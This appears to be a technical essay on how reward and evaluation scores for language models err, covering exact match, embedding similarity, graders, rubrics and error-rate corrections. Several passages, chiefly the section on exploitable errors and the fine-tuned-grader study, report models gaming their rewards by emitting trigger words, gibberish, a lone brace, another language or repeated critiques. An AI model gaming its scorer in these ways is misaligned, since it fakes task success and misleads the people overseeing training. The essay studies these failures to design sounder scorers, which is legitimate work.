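Training on exact match gave the lowest exact-match accuracy with all three seeds. If the reward made no difference, the probability of this would be 1 in 27. The last column suggests that the model did worse because it had less incentive to stop searching. Exact match gives a nearly right answer 0, the same score as a search that runs on too long to produce an answer. Among the multi-step questions that the models finished after two searches, the exact-match model was the most accurate.

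Jayadas and colleagues suspect that groups in which every answer scored zero caused the weakness, but they didn't record how often these occurred. Larger groups might have fixed the problem without partial credit. Longer training might have too, since one exact-match run recovered from 24.9% to 31.8% by step 310. The team also picked the best version of each model using the same benchmarks it reports, which inflates all the figures.

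Other comparisons have had mixed results. Jayadas and colleagues cite one in which training on token F1 also worked better than training on exact match, with a larger model of seven billion parameters, and another in which it worked worse, with models of three billion parameters or more. In the second, models trained on token F1 stopped giving answers, and F1 did better than exact match only after the researchers added a penalty. Partial credit can therefore help, but whether it does depends on more than the reward.

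A grader can also reduce the number of all-zero groups by accepting correct answers that exact match rejects. In *MMSearch-R1* (2025), a search agent that works with images and text reached 59.5% accuracy when trained with GPT-4o's verdicts as its reward and 55.7% when trained with exact match. GPT-4o also marked the final test, using the same instructions as in training, which may have favoured the model trained on its verdicts.

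No published study appears to have trained the same model separately on cosine distance and exact match for factual questions, then compared the resulting accuracy. Jayadas and colleagues list a semantic-similarity reward as future work. In the nearest comparison, *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, Plashchinsky (2025) trained versions of the 2019 model GPT-2 on five simple tasks, such as naming opposites and copying text. With a 0-1 reward, the models almost never scored and learned little. When the reward was cosine similarity to a stronger model's output, it rose on every task.

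Plashchinsky's two runs show that a graded reward gives a weak model something to learn from. But Plashchinsky plotted each run's own reward and reported no accuracy for either, so a higher cosine score may not mean more correct answers. In the task of naming opposites, for example, a model might score well by merely repeating the word it was given, because opposites can have similar vectors.

Indirect evidence suggests that word overlap works better than embedding similarity for scoring facts. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) tested several similarity measures inside a reward model that compares two instructions. Word-overlap F1 did better than BERTScore or embedding similarity, perhaps because "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have similar embeddings but no words in common.

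### Random errors

If a scorer's errors are random, the average gap in reward between correct and wrong answers is multiplied by Youden's J. If J is positive, the model still learns in the right direction, but from a weaker signal. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the size of the effect.

In an analysis described by Gupta and Joshi, Rad and colleagues (2026) predict that a model learns at a speed proportional to J when J is positive, drifts aimlessly when J is zero, and collapses when J is negative. Experiments on computer code agreed with these predictions, except that false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. With J at 0.3, models scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors.

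Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that the arrangement of the errors matters as well as their number. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write short programs, rewarded it for the share of unit tests passed, and flipped some of the results. In one version they flipped all the results in a group together, with probability p. A flip reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so the average signal is 1 − 2p times its normal size, or 60% at p = 0.2.

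The final models were within 1 percentage point of the error-free result for p up to 0.2, and within about 2 points at p = 0.3. The margins of error are wider than these differences, so the true loss could be larger. Performance dropped substantially once p reached 0.4.

Flipping answers one at a time did more damage than flipping whole groups, because it scrambles the ranking within a group. At p = 0.1, the best reward was 0.864 with individual flips (from only two runs), 0.891 with whole-group flips and 0.900 without errors. J was 0.8 in both noisy cases, so it doesn't fully predict the damage. Exact match probably makes mistakes more like the individual flips, because whether it errs depends on how each answer is written.

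Tolerance to noise also depends on the model. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30%. Some of the Qwen models' apparent tolerance may have little to do with learning from the score. Random rewards improved a math-specialized version of Qwen2.5 by 21.4 points on the same benchmark, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards, while models from other families gained little or got worse. One possible explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the benchmark's problems.

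Errors made by real checkers also measurably reduce the trained model's accuracy. When Xu and colleagues corrected the false negatives in their mathematics training, average accuracy rose from 51.8% to 54.5%. Wrong gold answers are harmful too, especially if they match mistakes the model already tends to make. Zhu and Kang found that training on such answers lowered mathematics accuracy by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the labels and by 9.8 points when they made up all of them.

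### Errors that a model can exploit

If a scorer always accepts answers with some feature, the model can learn to produce that feature every time. A random error rewards a particular wrong answer only occasionally. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker accepted any answer to an arithmetic problem that contained the word "python". Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the checker instead accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a feature that worked only half the time.

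A low error rate before training doesn't show that a scorer will stay accurate during training. If a feature makes the scorer accept wrong answers, but few wrong answers have it at first, a test on a fixed set of answers will show few false positives. But training can reinforce the feature even if the model produces it only occasionally. Models can learn to avoid false negatives in a similar way. One model began answering in Chinese because its checker rejected correct answers in English.

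Models can also exploit similarity scores, as with the mixed languages in the Tibetan study. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for writing critiques similar to those people had written. When the reward was recall, the share of human points covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. Using F1 as the reward should discourage this because F1 also counts precision, but after longer training the model learned to raise its score by repeating the same critique.

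### A rule and a fine-tuned grader

Huang and colleagues used the same setup to train a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with different scoring methods. They used the rule-based checker Math-Verify either alone or with a small language-model grader that reviewed only the answers Math-Verify had rejected. One grader was an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the other was the same model fine-tuned for grading. On a fixed set of answers, fine-tuning had raised the grader's average precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

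| Reward | Best average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0% |
| Math-Verify and the ordinary grader | 57.3% |
| Math-Verify and the fine-tuned grader | 55.6% |

The fine-tuned grader was better at scoring fixed answers but worse for training. After about 450 steps, its reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's ratings of the trained model's answers fell, and training eventually collapsed. The model had learned to output a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish, which the grader accepted. The rule didn't prevent this because the grader reviewed every answer the rule rejected.

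The ordinary grader had the same weakness. It accepted 24% of empty symbols in a separate test, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to discover this. A stronger model might exploit it. They also tried a third grader, which gives a verdict without writing its reasoning first. It accepted almost none of the nonsense answers, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. These results suggest that a grader can be safe to train on, but that its accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to whether it is safe.

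### Graded scores within a rule's verdicts

*Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026) uses a weighted sum to combine cosine similarity, an inference model's output and the overlap in names. It gives 1 if the total is above a threshold and −1 otherwise. Depending on the weights, a high cosine similarity can offset a contradiction. The threshold also brings back the problem of groups with identical scores.

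HERO, the method that Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, propose, keeps the rule's verdict in charge. A checker first sorts a group's answers into rejected and accepted. A reward model then ranks the answers within each set, and the program rescales its scores to fit two separate ranges:

rejected answers: from −α to α

accepted answers: from 1 − β to 1 + β

With α and β both at 0.05, rejected answers receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. A rejected answer therefore can't outrank an accepted one, however highly the reward model scores it. HERO also weights questions up to twice as heavily as normal when the reward model's scores for them vary widely.

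Tao and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on 2,000 mathematics problems with easily checked answers. They tested it on similar problems and on others whose answers are hard for a rule to check:

| Reward | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| Reward model alone | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |

The gains were smaller for a weaker model, about two points over the better of the two single rewards. Ranking the rejected answers mattered more than ranking the accepted ones. Ranking the rejected answers raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on easily checked problems and from 62.2% to 68.4% on the harder ones. This fits the fact that a rule alone provides no training signal when every answer in a group scores zero.

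HERO is also most vulnerable to the reward model's errors in those groups. If the rule rejects every answer, the reward model's scores alone determine which one is reinforced, and dividing by the standard deviation can turn even a narrow range of scores into full-sized advantages. The reward model in these tests was specialised for mathematics. Tao and colleagues didn't test cosine similarity in its place, but it would push the model towards whichever wrong answer in an all-wrong group was most similar to the reference, which might be the one with a single altered fact.

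### The probability of the reference answer

Another kind of reward is higher when the model's reasoning makes the reference answer more likely. After the model writes its reasoning, the program computes how likely the model would be to give the reference answer next, without comparing two texts.

Suppose one line of reasoning gives the gold answer a probability of 10% and another gives it 2%. If the model writes one answer after each, there is an 88% chance that neither matches the gold answer and exact match scores both 0. The probabilities always rank the first above the second. Gupta and Joshi describe a method called VeriFree that uses the gold answer's probability as the reward. When a question has only one correct answer, this probability equals the average exact-match score that the reasoning would get over many attempts. VeriFree therefore has the same aim as exact match, but its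 reward doesn't depend on which answer the model happens to write after the reasoning.

VeriFree can also give too little credit to correct answers worded differently from the reference. If the reference is "1989", reasoning that leads the model to write "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" may earn little, because the model was unlikely to begin its answer with the bare year. Adding equivalent answers to the reference helped only slightly. A related method, RLPR, averages the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens. On general questions, its score had an AUROC of about 0.90 against human labels, compared with 0.69 for a grader and 0.61 for a rule. Such rewards still give correct paraphrases too little credit.

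*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithm of the probability, and also trains the model directly to predict the reference answer after its own reasoning. The method, JEPO, needs no checker, so it can learn from long references such as mathematical proofs. On mathematics with short answers, it did as well as training with a rule-based reward. On proofs, models trained with JEPO gave the reference proof a higher probability than models trained by plain imitation. This measures how well a model predicts one particular proof, and a model could improve on it without writing valid proofs more often.

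## Which score suits which task, and how to check the choice

The best score for a task depends mainly on how many correct answers it has and how much their wording can vary. This table lists tasks from most to least verifiable.

| Task | Score to start with | Error to expect | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Exact match on the option | The program can't find the letter and rejects a right choice | Only one option is correct |
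| Numbers | Rule-based checker with units and a tolerance | It rejects a correct answer in an unusual form | Rules can convert most equivalent forms |
| Short facts | List of aliases, then a grader for answers not on it | The list misses paraphrases, and the grader accepts some near misses | Few answers are correct, but each has many wordings |
| Code | Unit tests | A faulty program passes | Very different programs can do the same job |
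| Translation | Trained quality score or grader, plus a check of names and numbers | A fluent translation with one wrong detail passes | Wording can vary, but the facts can't |
| Summaries | Check of each claim against the source, plus a list of points to cover | A distortion or an omission goes unnoticed | A reference summary is one of many good ones |
| Advice | Expert rubric, plus a separate fact check | A false statement that no criterion covers | Good advice can take many forms |
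| Creative writing | Readers' ratings, or their choices between two texts | Readers reward length or a familiar style | No reference text defines success |

The form of the answer can matter as much as the subject. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), a strict symbolic checker misgraded about 8.7% of mathematics responses, mostly where the answers had compound or unusual forms. On competition problems whose answers are all integers, it misgraded 0.7%.

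Scoring rules also have to fit the question. For questions with several correct options, one prompt in *CompassVerifier* instructs the model to reject a response unless every part matches. Another allows a 1% error on decimal numbers, which would be too much for an exact price.

The recommendations for translation, summaries and creative writing have less direct evidence behind them than those for mathematics and short facts. For example, readers' choices are a reasonable way to score a story, but they measure those particular readers' taste.

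### Similarity above 99% on Reddit questions

On an open-ended task, a good answer can be farther from the reference answer than a poor one. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) collected Reddit questions from September 2025 for *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*. The reference answer to each question was a language model's summary of the human replies. Four open models then answered 11,515 of the questions.

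The average cosine similarity to the reference was between 99.1% and 99.5% for every model. BLEU-1, a measure of shared words, was between 0.6% and 7.6%. Krishnappa and colleagues conclude that the models preserved the meaning of the references in different words.

Their own examples make this hard to accept. One question was about the strangest unsolved mystery, and the reference included the pyramids, the Bermuda Triangle and a missing TV remote. One model's answer was the disappearance of Amelia Earhart, which isn't in the reference, and it scored 99.52%. That is a good answer, but it isn't a paraphrase of the reference. For another question, a bare list of 23 common workplace words scored 97.95%, even though the reference was a description of the kinds of replies people had posted.

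An inference model classified only 3% to 9% of the responses as implied by the reference, although a text normally implies its own paraphrase. It classified 86% to 90% as neither implied nor contradicted. This may be partly because the references describe a discussion, and such a description seldom implies any one direct answer.

The encoder probably explains much of the uniformity. Krishnappa and colleagues averaged the token vectors of RoBERTa-large, a general language model. Without contrastive training, such averages are usually a poor way to compare texts. A simple control would compare each response with the reference for a different question. If those mismatched pairs also scored 98% or 99%, the high scores would show little more than that both texts were in English.

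The scores varied a little between models. For example, 59% of Mistral-7B's responses scored above 99.5%, compared with 11% of Gemma-2-9B's. But nobody rated the quality of the responses, so these differences might reflect length or style. Cosine similarity also ranked Gemma-2-9B above GPT-OSS-20B, while BERTScore ranked it just below. An encoder trained to compare texts would probably spread the scores out, but a low score for the Earhart answer still wouldn't measure its quality.

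### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one judgment about a whole answer with several yes-or-no checks. In an example from *BLUEX v2*, an exam question asks what ATP, a molecule that supplies cells with energy, does in muscle contraction. The rubric has three criteria:

1. The response says that ATP supplies the energy.
2. It mentions that the cross-bridges between the muscle's filaments come apart.
3. It names the proteins actin and myosin.

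A response that meets the first and third criteria but not the second scores 6.67 out of 10. Its wording and order don't affect the score, and a reader can see which criterion it missed.

Two other studies tested graders on rubrics for health advice and exam answers. In *PanCanBench*, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) had cancer specialists write 3,130 criteria for 282 questions from patients and their families. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared five graders' verdicts with human verdicts on chemistry answers and replies from health chatbots.

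| Study | Answers | Grader with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BLUEX v2* | Brazilian entrance exams | 89.5% and 87.0% of criteria | 94.5% of criteria |
| Zhao and colleagues | Advice on pancreatic cancer | kappa of 0.53 | kappa of 0.52 |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Chemistry | 76% to 81% of criteria | – |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Health chatbots | 70% to 80% of criteria | – |

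The percentages aren't comparable with the kappas, which correct for chance agreement. In the cancer study, the grader agreed with the specialists about as well as the specialists agreed with each other, but agreement was low in both cases. A better grader wouldn't help much there, because the specialists often disagreed about whether a response met a criterion.

Agreement also varies by criterion. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) replaced one of several human raters with a model to grade student answers in economics and medicine. Agreement among the raters fell on 12 of the 103 criteria, so an average over the whole rubric can hide criteria that a model grades badly.

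Criteria with several levels are harder to interpret than yes-or-no checks. On one set of ratings of chatbot replies, Rao and Callison-Burch found that always giving the same rating would match the human label 60% of the time, while the three language-model graders matched it 39% to 55% of the time. A tester should therefore check whether a grader matches human labels more often than a constant rating would.

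A grader needs to be checked for agreement with people as well as for consistency. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on 97.2% of criteria across repeated runs. Its verdicts were stable, but a grader that repeated the same mistakes every time would have scored 100% on this measure.

A rubric's main weakness is that it covers only what its writer anticipated. In the cancer study, the model o3 had the highest rubric score, 82.3%, but made factual errors more often than the other GPT-family models. Another model called the chemotherapy drug Abraxane a targeted therapy, a kind of mistake the rubrics often missed. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a fact check, which split each response into claims and counted a claim as false only if two models with web access both rejected it. On 100 responses that people also checked, its false-positive rate was 5.8% and its false-negative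 rate was 3.2%.

Expert-written rubrics are expensive, but a language model can write rubrics instead. In the cancer study, using model-written rubrics raised scores by 17.9 points on average but kept the models in roughly the same order. Model-written rubrics may therefore be good enough for ranking models, but not for deciding whether advice is complete enough to give to patients.

### Diversity, search and agreement

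Embedding distance remains useful when the tester wants to know how alike texts are. *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025), part of a guide for developers, advises against using similarity scores to judge output in most applications. It recommends specific pass-or-fail checks instead, but accepts embeddings for search and for measuring diversity.

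To measure diversity, a tester embeds several responses to the same prompt and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs. A lower average means more varied responses. The average doesn't show whether stories differ in plot or only in wording. Incoherent text could lower it too, so the tester also needs to measure quality.

Embeddings can find related texts with little compute, such as passages that might answer a question or near-duplicate questions in a benchmark. They can also flag responses on the wrong subject, which usually lie far from the reference. A person or a grader can then check these texts, so a mistake in the similarity score matters less.

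Some questions have no right answer to compare with. In *Robusto-2*, Cespedes, Chincha and colleagues (2026) asked ten people from Lima, ten from New York and ten models questions about short driving videos, including what would have had to happen for the driver to crash. They used embeddings to choose videos on which the models' answers differed widely, and later to compare the models' answers with people's. They point out that two models with the same misunderstanding would look as similar as two that were both right.

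### Checking a score against human labels

A tester can check any of these scores on a sample of real responses:

1. Draw a random sample from every model and every prompt in the comparison.
2. Ask people to mark each response right or wrong without seeing its score.
3. Compute the false-positive and false-negative rates separately for each model.
4. Add paraphrases of the reference answers and versions with one altered fact, and report those results separately.
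5. Set any threshold on one group of answers, then test it unchanged on answers to other questions, written by other people or models.

The sample should be random because hard cases exaggerate how often the scorer is wrong in ordinary use. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) studied a scorer that flags unsupported claims in responses about invented films, cities and scientists. With one neutral prompt, 96% of the claims it flagged in a balanced sample were in fact unsupported, compared with 67% in a sample with many hard cases. Hard cases are still useful for finding the scorer's faults.

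Measuring error rates separately for each side of a comparison shows whether a scorer's errors favour one side. Crayton's scorer had a high overall F1 of 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six prompts. Each prompt had only 48 responses, so some of this variation could be chance.

In a larger check on 300 matched cases, the increase in unsupported claims measured by the scorer was 9.3 percentage points when the prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge, compared with the neutral prompt. With the reference labels, the increase was 2.3 points and could have been chance. A language model supplied those labels, so they may also contain errors.

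Hiding the score from the people who label the answers prevents it from influencing them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labeling form showed the judge's verdict, which may have made the judge look more accurate than it was.

The last step applies to a grader's instructions as well as to a cosine threshold, which can fail on new texts. Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt built a grader that scores answers from 0 to 5 (*Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, 2026). It gave the expert's exact score in 55% of cases and came within one point in 91.66%. But they had refined the grader's prompt on the same 100 answers, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. Those answers were also deliberately padded or incomplete, so they are a poor guide to the error rate on typical answers.

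### Answers with altered facts

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can We Trust the Judges?"), built a test from 100 long answers to questions that people had typed into Google. For each answer, a program made five versions:

1. A language model paraphrased the original answer without changing its facts.
2. The program marked details such as dates, names and quantities, but left out any that shared important words with the question.
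3. A language model ranked the remaining details by importance, and the program divided the most important ones into four groups.
4. A language model altered one group at a time, and each new version kept the earlier errors.

A good measure of accuracy should fall as an answer accumulates errors. Gharsallah and colleagues tested this with Kendall's tau, which is −1 if the score always falls and 0 if it has no relation to the number of errors. Six language models acting as judges had values between −0.70 and −0.86. Methods that split the answer into claims and checked each one had values between −0.94 and −0.96. The test didn't include a score based on embeddings.

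Checking claims separately therefore seems better for counting errors in a long answer, but the test somewhat favours that approach. In one example, the question is which country the United States won its independence from. The first three altered answers give wrong dates but still name Britain, and only the last changes Britain to Spain. A judge that accepted the first three would be right that they answer the question, but it would score lower on the test. Before copying the method, a tester should decide whether every fact matters or only those that answer the question.

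For short answers, a tester can write one paraphrase of each gold answer and several wrong versions, each with a different detail changed, such as a number or a name. The paraphrase and the wrong versions should each share about the same number of words with the gold answer, or the test may measure wording instead of accuracy.

### Correcting the measured accuracy

Suppose model A is right 70% of the time and model B 60% of the time. A tester scores both with a rule-based checker and with a cosine threshold. The error rates are invented but plausible:

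| | Checker | Cosine threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1% | 50% |
| False-negative rate | 12% | 5% |
| Youden's J | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Measured accuracy, model A | 61.9% | 81.5% |
| Measured accuracy, model B | 53.2% | 77.0% |
| Gap between the models | 8.7 points | 4.5 points |

The checker understates both models' accuracy, and the cosine threshold overstates it. Both scores rank the models correctly, but the cosine threshold shrinks the gap between the models by more than half. If the models answer separate sets of questions, the gap exceeds its margin of error with about 250 questions per model using the checker, about 620 using the cosine threshold, and about 170 using a scoring method that made no errors.

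The correction described earlier recovers the true figures:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − false-positive rate) / J

For model A, the checker gives (61.9% − 1%) / 0.87, and the cosine threshold gives (81.5% − 50%) / 0.45. Both equal 70%.

In practice the tester has only estimates of the error rates. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. Let p be the measured accuracy on n responses, θ the corrected accuracy, a the false-positive rate from m₀ wrong answers, and b the false-negative rate from m₁ correct ones:

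variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + θ² × b(1 − b)/m₁ ] / J²

With 1,000 responses and labels for 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the margin of error on model A's estimated accuracy of 70% is about 6 points for the checker and 11 points for the cosine threshold. At 70% accuracy, the tester would need to label about 330 random responses to find 100 wrong ones.

Most of the checker's uncertainty comes from its false-negative rate, so labels for correct answers reduce it more than labels for wrong ones. With 170 correct and 30 wrong answers, the margin falls to 5.4 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten answers of each kind first, then using the results to decide how many more of each to collect.

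*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. On 164 labeled pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly marked 61 of the 70 similar pairs as similar, but also marked 3 of the other 94, which gives a J of 0.84. If it then marked 5% of a large set as similar, the corrected estimate would be only about 2%, because most of the pairs it marked would not be similar.

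With too few labels, the correction can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated one of the rates for a film catalogue from only three labeled examples, and three of its four corrected figures for that catalogue were below zero.

The correction can also make a comparison worse if the models have different error rates. Suppose the cosine threshold accepts 75% of model B's wrong answers instead of 50%, because B's wording is closer to the reference answers. B's measured accuracy rises to 87%, which is 5.5 points above A's. Correcting both scores with A's rates gives 82.2% for B and 70% for A, which widens B's false lead to 12.2 points. Recovering B's true accuracy of 60% requires B's own rates.

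*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found this problem in real data. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points. The judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5.

Another method averages the human labels for each model's responses, then adjusts that average according to how the judge's verdicts on all the responses differ from its verdicts on the labeled ones. In the biology test, this method put Gemma 3 ahead by 14.9 points, about three times its true lead. When J is this low, the tester needs a better scorer or many more human labels.

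### Layered and weighted scores

A layered score applies a simple rule first and uses a grader only for answers the rule can't check. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a program compares answers to search tasks with a list of gold answers, and a language model reviews those that don't match. For mathematics, the model grades only problems whose reference answer is a description that no rule can check.

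Reviewing the rejected answers lowers the false-negative rate but can only raise the false-positive rate. Suppose the checker from the example above passes its rejected answers to a grader that accepts 70% of the correct ones:

| | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 1% | 12% | 0.87 |
| With a grader that accepts 5% of the wrong answers it sees | 6% | 3.6% | 0.90 |
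| With a grader that accepts 10% of them | 11% | 3.6% | 0.86 |

The grader improves J only if it accepts fewer than about 8.5% of the wrong answers. The tester has to measure this rate on answers the checker has rejected, because they may be harder to grade than a random sample. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, GPT-5.5 accepted some answers that the strict checker had rejected. About 68% of these either were correct but couldn't be read by the checker, or had a faulty reference answer. Most of the rest were presumably wrong.

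A single accuracy figure for a layered score doesn't show how often the grader decided the result. If one model writes in an unusual format, the grader will judge more of its answers and may accept some that the rule would reject. Reporting the share of answers that went to the grader and each layer's error rates makes this visible.

Adding a second grader may not help much either, because graders tend to make the same mistakes. When Rao and Callison-Burch passed one grader's uncertain verdicts to another, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single grader, even when they used the human labels to choose the thresholds.

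A weighted score averages different measures. Ragas, a toolkit for testing language-model applications, has one called *Answer Correctness*, which combines embedding similarity with an F1 based on separate claims. In its example, the reference answer is that Einstein was born in Germany in 1879, and the response is that he was born in Spain in 1879. The response has one correct claim (1879), one false claim (Spain) and one missing claim (Germany), so its F1 is 0.5.

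A response that said only that Einstein was born in Germany would have an F1 of 0.67, because it leaves out the year but says nothing false. Suppose the embedding similarities are 0.95 for the response with the wrong country and 0.75 for the incomplete one. Averaging F1 and similarity with equal weights gives the false response 0.73 and the incomplete one 0.71, which wrongly ranks the false response higher.

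*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) avoids this by requiring correctness first. If a judge finds that the answer conflicts with the gold answer, the score is zero. Otherwise the score is the percentage of required facts the answer contains. If the judge is right about both Einstein responses, the false one gets 0 and the incomplete one gets 50.

This rule makes the judge's mistakes affect the score more, since one wrong rejection removes all credit for a complete answer. An average of 60 could also mean that every answer was correct but contained only 60% of the facts, or that 60% of the answers were perfect and the rest were wrong. Publishing correctness and completeness separately would distinguish the two cases.
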